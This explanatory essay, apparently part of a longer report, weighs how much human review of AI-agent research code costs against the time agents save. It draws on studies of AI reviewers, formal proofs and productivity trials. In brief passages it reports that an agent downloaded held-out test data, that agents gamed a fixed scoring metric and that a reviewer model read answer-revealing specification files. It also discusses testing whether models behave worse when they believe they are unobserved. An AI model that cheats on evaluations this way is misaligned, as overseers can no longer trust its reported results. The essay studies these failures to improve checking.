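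F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged claims that were altered, with recall, the share of altered claims that the reviewer flagged. A reviewer that finds 24 of the 25 altered claims and raises one false alarm scores 0.96. A reviewer that flags only five claims, four of them correctly, scores 0.27, while flagging all 50 claims without reading them would score 0.67. An AI reviewer that sees only the finished report is therefore close to useless for this purpose, even if its comments sound expert.

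The reviewers did worse with records from two other research systems, even though those records contained the evidence. One report left out a warning that the agent had chosen and tested its model on the same data. All three reviewers missed this because the evidence was scattered over several experiments. Records need to be well organised as well as complete.

Queen and colleagues point out that the benchmark doesn't measure whether the science is correct. Every altered claim contradicted something in the record. If the agent's code drops the unanswered questions, the code, the log and the report all show 75%, so there is no contradiction to find. The method can still catch some errors that reading the final code would miss. The AI reviewer discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data and could identify the round in which this happened. The team went back to the checkpoint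 from the end of round 5, blocked the download and ran the later rounds again.

AI reviewers also check code, which human reviewers often skip for lack of time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* examines 82 papers whose peer reviews *Nature* and its sister journals published. Authors had submitted code with 74% of the papers. In one case, an AI reviewer found that a chemistry program solved its central equation without checking for a known numerical problem, and ran a small example that made the program crash. However, the 45 scientists who judged the reviews found that the AI reviewers raised more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper. Many of these errors came from not knowing a subfield's conventions.

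The same study gives a reason not to rely on several AI reviewers. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, against 3% for pairs of people. These figures cover only what the reviewers noticed, but reviewers who notice the same things probably miss the same things too.

Zietsman (2026) tested shared blind spots more directly, although on a very small scale. Each of his experiments used five short Python functions with one planted bug each, and each reviewer examined each function five times without being told what it should do. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes such as a leap-year rule without its exception for centuries. Claude found all of them every time. In the second, the bugs broke a convention of some profession, and Claude's detection rate ran from 100% for a wrong insurance calculation to 0% for a method of estimating interest rates that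 is normal elsewhere but wrong in bond markets. The third experiment used four AI reviewers:

| What the function does | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assigns a time to the right gas-trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Checks a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
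| Calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Checks the order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. In all five of Zietsman's runs, Claude confidently gave the swapped values as the official ones. An AI author that made the same mistake would have written the bug, and an AI reviewer from the same model family would have approved it.

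The author and the reviewer share blind spots partly because they learned from much the same text and so hold many of the same wrong beliefs. The reviewer also has only the code itself to check against. Using a different model helps with the first problem, as Gemini did with the fuel rule, but not with the second. Zietsman discovered by accident that a written statement of the correct convention helps with the second. In a first attempt at his second experiment, the descriptions inside the functions stated that convention, and he had to remove them because the reviewer was simply comparing the code with the description.

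Zietsman designed the bugs to support his argument, so his percentages aren't typical detection rates. The pattern still fits the five silent errors. An AI reviewer should be good at finding the scaling leak and the dead setting, but not the weak baseline, which takes outside knowledge to recognise.

Suppose that one of the two result-changing defects in the invented experiment is a dead setting and the other is a weak baseline. A person has a 50% chance of catching each, while an AI reviewer has a 90% chance of catching the first and a 10% chance of catching the second. The chance that at least one defect gets past both reviewers is 48%, and adding a second AI reviewer that misses the same defects doesn't change it. If the researcher instead writes down how long the baseline should train, and this raises the AI reviewer's chance of catching the second defect to 90%, the chance that at least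 one gets through drops to about 10%. These probabilities are made up, but one sentence about what the experiment was meant to do can easily reduce the risk more than another reviewer would.

Running the same AI reviewer again isn't a substitute either. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) had AI reviewers look for eight planted defects, three times each. Two sets of runs with identical first-round prompts succeeded in 15 and 20 of the 24 attempts, so a single run is a poor measure of how good a reviewer is. But in 21 of the 32 combinations of defect and review set-up, all three repeats agreed, either finding the defect or missing it. If the runs had been independent, about 14 would have agreed. With only eight defects this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reviewer tends to miss the same defects each time.

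People spend time on an AI reviewer's comments, including false alarms and trivial ones. A checker can reduce that time by asking for a specific line and a way to reproduce each problem. The reviewer also shouldn't have access to anything that gives the answer away. In Zietsman's first run with Gemini, the program found his specification files on the computer and read them before answering.

### Machine-checked proofs

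In formal verification, a person or an AI system writes a precise statement about a program and a mathematical proof that the statement is true, and a small trusted program checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every case, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. Nobody needs to read the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an unreliable agent wrote it.

Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs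 built from these libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical model of one type of computer.

Proofs that a program never crashes are valuable for security, but all five silent errors would pass them. An experiment needs a statement about the result, such as:

for every list of results, accuracy = number of correct answers ÷ number of questions

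No program that drops the unanswered questions can satisfy this statement, so an attempt to prove it would fail and expose the error. But if the agent also writes the statement and ends it with "number of answered questions", the faulty code satisfies it and the proof is valid. A person then has to read one line instead of 250, but checking that line still requires knowing what the experiment was for.

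Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about software in general: as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, but there is independent evidence that assumptions matter. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how running a verified version of the zlib compression library on many generated inputs exposed a memory error. The error was in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof, which the proof didn't cover.

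A proof could in principle rule out two more of the silent errors. One proof would show that no change to the test rows can alter the scaled training data, which extends the earlier test with one extreme row to every possible row. The other would show that the optimizer always receives the learning rate the user typed. A typical experiment calls large libraries for its mathematics, and a proof would have to cover those or assume they work. For a script that will run once, the two tests in the table give most of the benefit for a few minutes' work. A proof makes more sense for code that hundreds of experiments share, such as a scoring program.

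No proof can show that 50 epochs is a fair amount of training for the baseline, or that the rows of a dataset come from different patients. A checker can verify that both models train for the same number of epochs, but the baseline may need twice as many to reach its published score.

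## What review costs and how much of the saved time it takes

Tests, software rules and AI reviewers do some of the checking, but a person still has to decide what the experiment was meant to do and whether the code does it. The time this takes reduces the time saved by using the agent.

### Human hours with an agent

A person who hands an experiment to an agent spends time instructing it, reviewing what it delivers and repairing the defects that the review turns up. The gain compares those hours with the hours the same work takes by hand:

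gain = time by hand ÷ (instructing + reviewing + repairing)

The formula counts only human time. An agent that runs all night costs money for computing, but the researcher can sleep.

In the invented example, writing the experiment by hand takes 20 hours. Suppose the researcher needs 1 hour to instruct the agent, 4 hours to read the 1,200 lines at 300 lines an hour, and 1 hour to fix the defects they find.

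| Review | Instructing | Reviewing | Repairing | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 20 times |
| One reader | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | 3.3 times |
| Two readers | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 2 times |

Review time also sets a ceiling on the gain. Four hours of reading is a fifth of the 20 hours, so the gain can't exceed 20 ÷ 4 = 5, even if the agent works instantly, needs no instructions and leaves nothing to repair. In general,

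gain ≤ time by hand ÷ review time

This is a case of Amdahl's law from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

Better agents therefore help less than one might expect. An agent that made no mistakes would save the hour of repair but raise the gain only from 3.3 to 4, because the researcher would still have to read every line to check for mistakes. Halving the reading time would raise the gain to 5.

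The gain also depends heavily on reading speed. At 80 lines an hour, roughly the pace of Basili and Selby's professionals, reading takes 15 hours and the gain shrinks to 1.2. At 520 lines an hour, the gain grows to 4.6, but the reviewers who read at that speed in Baum and colleagues' experiment found only 35% of the defects.

### Adding the cost of a wrong result

By the gain alone, the best policy is never to review anything. The calculation needs one more term, for the time people lose when a wrong result gets through:

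expected cost = human hours + chance that the result is wrong × hours lost if it is

The lost hours include following up a false lead, rerunning the experiment and correcting any work that relied on the wrong result. In the invented example, two of the defects change the result, so without review it is certain to be wrong. If each reader has an independent 50% chance of catching each defect, the result is still wrong 75% of the time after one reader and 44% after two.

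In the last row of the table below, quicker checks replace most of the reading. The researcher spends an hour on cases with known answers, half an hour marking a sample of 60 answers, and 50 minutes reading the 250 lines that measure accuracy. Together, these checks are assumed to have an 80% chance of catching each defect that changes the results. That figure is invented, like the rest of the example.

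| Check | Human hours | Chance the result is wrong | Expected cost if a wrong result loses 5 hours | If it loses 40 hours | If it loses 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 6 | 41 | 201 |
| One reader | 6 | 75% | 10 | 36 | 156 |
| Two readers | 10 | 44% | 12 | 28 | 98 |
| Cheaper checks and a short read | 4.3 | 36% | 6 | 19 | 76 |

Reading the code takes more time than it saves if a wrong result would waste only an afternoon. If a colleague will spend five weeks (200 hours) building on the result, even two readers are too few, because a third independent reader would reduce the expected loss from 98 hours to 61.

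Of the options in the first three rows, skipping the reading takes the least total time when a wrong result wastes less than 16 hours, and two readers take the least when it wastes more. A single reader never takes the least, because one person has to catch both defects and does so only a quarter of the time. But if the readers have similar blind spots, so that the second misses 80% of what the first missed, a single reader takes the least time when a wrong result wastes between 20 and 36 hours.

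The person who saves time by skipping review often isn't the one harmed by the mistake. A researcher who skips review saves 5 hours, but another team that trusted the result may lose 200. A researcher who counts only their own hours will therefore review too little. Some harm can't be measured in hours, such as the harm from releasing a model because a faulty experiment made it look safe.

### Trials of how much time AI saves

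The hours in the example are guesses, and people are bad at guessing them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

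Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to measure what developers were doing. In 44 tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI wrote. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

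A task that would take an hour without AI took roughly 1.19 hours with it, and review took about 9% of that, or 0.11 hours. Without any review, the task would still have taken about 1.08 hours, so review can't explain the whole slowdown. Developers also lost time on output they threw away. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the solution without it.

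The trial probably understates the share of time that review takes when an agent writes everything, because these developers still wrote much of the code themselves. It also left out the hours of the colleague who reviewed the pull request, counting only the author's time, including any spent on changes the reviewer requested.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The projects they studied averaged 1.1 million lines, and the developers knew them so well that an AI tool had little to add. The researchers write that their results are consistent with large gains in small new projects, and most experiment code fits that description. The tools they tested are also nearly two years old.

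METR tried to update the figure with a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones 4% less. Those savings correspond to gains of 1.2 and 1.04. Both estimates are uncertain. The ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include the possibility of no gain.

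METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mostly because people no longer want to work without AI:

- More developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it, which is the kind of task in the invented example.
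- Some never finished the tasks on which the coin flip ruled out AI.
- Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI, compared with an overall estimate of 6%. Neither estimate includes the tasks that developers withheld.

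Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but rely on people's own estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The reported speedup of 3 is close to the 3.3 in the invented example, but developers misjudged even the direction of the effect in 2025, so they may still overestimate its size.

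METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design in which everyone gets the same task. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Like the formula above, the pilot counts active human hours, but it compares two models and has no group without AI. The task is also easy to check, by timing the script.

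### Code arriving faster than people can read it

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also too high.

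The same report describes human code review as a new bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would now need a full eight-hour day to review eight times as much code at the same speed. Engineers can avoid this only by reading faster, leaving some code unread or handing part of the review to software, as Anthropic does.

There is little outside evidence on Anthropic's figures. METR examined internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

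Data from other companies suggests that the bottleneck is common. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. They compared trends at firms that had just adopted AI tools with trends at firms that hadn't yet. Agents made people more productive at coding, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the code changes needed revision. Repair time in the formula therefore rose along with review time.

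*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a similar pattern in records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains. The records come from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work and so has an interest in finding problems to track. The records also can't show that AI caused the extra bugs.

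Neither dataset covers research code. The firms also had a review process that delayed code when there was too much to review. A researcher who works alone has no such process, so too much code may lead to less checking instead of a delay.

A contributor who produces a lot of code in a day may still have read all of it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex program without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. In the invented example, 20 hours' worth of work takes 4 hours to read. At that rate, 24 hours' worth would take about 5 hours to read, which fits into a working day, but 100 hours' worth would take 20.

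The human time each experiment takes also limits how many a researcher can oversee. At 6 hours per experiment, a person working 40 hours a week can handle six or seven a week, however many agents are available. Agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's project produced 1,601 training methods. If each had taken 4 hours to read, one person would have needed more than three years to read them all.

### How scientists spend the time they save

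Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those who saved time with AI saved almost 7 hours a week on average and put most of it back into research (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites the survey as finding that, of the scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output. In the invented example, the agent saves 19 hours before any checking, and one reader's 4 hours take up 21% of that. Adding the hour of repair raises the share to 26%, just over the survey's threshold of a quarter, and adding a second reader raises it to 47%.

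Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes the 7 hours as a net saving. If the scientists had already subtracted their checking time, they have 7 extra hours. If they hadn't, someone who spends a quarter of the saved time on checking keeps a little over 5. Either way, most of them still save time. But the figures are estimates, and the survey covers every use of AI in research, including writing and literature searches. We also can't tell from it whether the checking was good enough. A scientist who spends 5% of the saved time on checking may have output that is easy to check, or may be missing errors.

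Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. All three authors work for or with OpenAI. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for instance by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision. They did so more often when the task needed more expertise, which is a sensible way to spend limited time. They may also have checked other answers by reading them or testing them outside the chat.

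In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own project, coding agents produced research faster than the two researchers could review it. The researchers gave groups of agents a topic, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs.

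Months of review may still save time if the same work would have taken years by hand. Gusev and Bernal Neira worry instead that journals and peer reviewers assume the author has already checked the work, when here nobody has. They released everything unedited, as it stood on 25 September 2026, so other researchers can now build on material that its producers haven't finished reading. Much larger releases have followed. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, which had reached different stages of verification. OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

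Checking can take longer than producing the result even for a single problem. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes how people and AI models settled a question about AdaBoost, a well-known machine-learning algorithm. They needed about two weeks and more than a hundred queries to find a counterexample, and over a month to verify it. The gain was still large, since the question had been open since 2012. Newer models later shrank the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and simplified the proof. A better agent can therefore reduce review time as well as writing time, if the researcher asks it for a simpler version before reading the first one.

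### When lighter checking is enough

The calculation so far compares reviewed agent code with code that took 20 hours to write by hand, and it treats the handwritten code as correct. Handwritten research code is rarely correct and seldom gets a thorough review. Direct measurements of how often it gets one are hard to find, but only a third of the scientists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed said they regularly use code review when programming. Agent code therefore shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection.

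A fairer comparison adds the expected time lost to a wrong result to both sides. Suppose a person's unreviewed code gives a wrong result in half of cases and the agent's unreviewed code always does. The person's version takes 20 hours plus half the time lost to a wrong result, and the agent's takes 1 hour plus all of it. The agent's version takes less time in total unless a wrong result wastes more than 38 hours. If the person's code is wrong as often as the agent's, the agent saves 19 hours no matter how much time a wrong result wastes.

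This is a good argument for using agents but a weaker one for not reviewing their code. Spending 3 or 4 of the 19 saved hours on review could produce a more reliable result than writing the code by hand and still save at least 15 hours. A person who spends 20 hours writing an experiment checks the code informally, even if no colleague ever reads it, because they see the data, the intermediate numbers and the odd failures along the way. A researcher who reads only the agent's report misses that check.

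Many experiments are also exploratory, and researchers can check those lightly. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that an unverified idea does no harm as long as everyone can see that it is provisional and nobody bases a claim or decision on it. They call the outstanding checks "verification debt" and propose naming the decisions that matter in advance, then checking whatever each one depends on before making it. The article is a commentary and doesn't test this, but the arithmetic supports it.

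Suppose agents run 20 exploratory experiments, each like the invented one. Two of the ideas really work, and six others seem to work because of a defect. Reading the code for all 20 experiments takes 80 hours, while reading it for only the eight that look promising takes 32.

| | Read all 20 | Read the 8 promising ones |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Reading | 80 hours | 32 hours |
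| Repairing | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| Total | 120 hours | 60 hours |
| Gain over 400 hours by hand | 3.3 times | 6.7 times |

Selective reading doubles the gain and exceeds the earlier ceiling of 5, because most of the code goes unread. But six of the eight promising results are false, so the results a researcher most wants to believe need the most careful checking. The policy also misses defects that hide a real improvement, because the experiment then looks like a failure and nobody reads its code. One easy precaution is to include among the 20 an idea that is already known to work and see whether it comes out as promising.

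Quicker checks reduce the reading further, as the last row of the expected-cost table suggests. In that row the researcher spends 4.3 hours in total, a gain of 4.6 hours, and has a lower chance of a wrong result than with two readers. The row assumes an 80% detection rate, but the quicker checks would still beat two independent readers on both time and reliability at any rate above 75%. The researcher can also reuse them. The known cases for the accuracy code take an hour to prepare once and then work for every later experiment that uses the same measure, whereas reading starts again with each new program.

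### Which alignment experiments are cheap to check

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of its experiments take an agent days to run and a person minutes to confirm, while others need nearly as much thought to check as to design. How long the check takes depends little on the length of the code. Celik and Al-Hashimi make the same point about AI output in general, since a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

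| What the agent sets out to do | A quick check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Find a prompt that makes a model break its rules | Send the prompt again and read the reply | Very little |
| Make a training program run faster | Time both versions and compare their outputs | Whether small differences in the output matter |
| Find which models a colleague has secretly trained to misbehave | Compare the agent's list with the colleague's | Whether planted misbehaviour resembles the natural kind |
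| Train a strong model on a weak model's labels | Score its predictions against labels the agent has never seen | Whether the method uses the weak model and works on other data |
| Measure how deceptive a model is | None | Whether the measure tracks deception |
| Show that a model doesn't have a dangerous tendency | Plant the tendency in a copy and see whether the test finds it | Whether the test would notice other forms of it |
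| Show that a safety method will work on more capable models | None until those models exist | Nearly everything |

The first four have a right answer that doesn't depend on the agent's code. The researcher can write a short scoring script, keep it where the agent can't change it, and ignore most of the 1,200 lines. Anthropic gives each new model a task of the second kind, speeding up a program, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, but confirming either result takes only as long as running the program. Anthropic notes that the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so this speedup doesn't predict how much faster real training would become.

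A fixed score makes checking quick, but the agent can game it, as the weak-to-strong project showed. Wen and colleagues also had to check the agents' methods, though this still took far less time than inventing them would have.

Experiments that measure a vague property take much more work to check, because the agent has to invent the measure as well as apply it. If an agent reports that a model is deceptive in 4% of conversations, the researcher can rerun the code and get 4% again. But to find out whether those conversations involve deception, somebody has to read a sample of them, agree with colleagues about what counts, and look for deceptive conversations that the measure missed. The personality paper in the evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues had this problem, because its agent measured traits mainly by counting words.

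Reports that something is absent need extra care because a broken test can produce them too. Suppose an agent tests whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching, but the setting meant to tell the model it is unobserved never takes effect. The model behaves the same in both conditions, and the agent reports no sign of the problem. The result doesn't look odd, and it is the one most people hoped for. Planting the behaviour in a copy of the model exposes this fault, but it can't show that the test would catch misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

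The time needed to judge such experiments can be small compared with the time saved. If a project takes three months by hand and an expert needs three days to grade the agent's version, review takes about a twentieth of the original time, so the agent can speed up the work by at most about 20 times. Finding the expert is the harder problem. The graders in the evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions themselves. If agents do those months of work instead, fewer people will learn enough to do the three days of checking.
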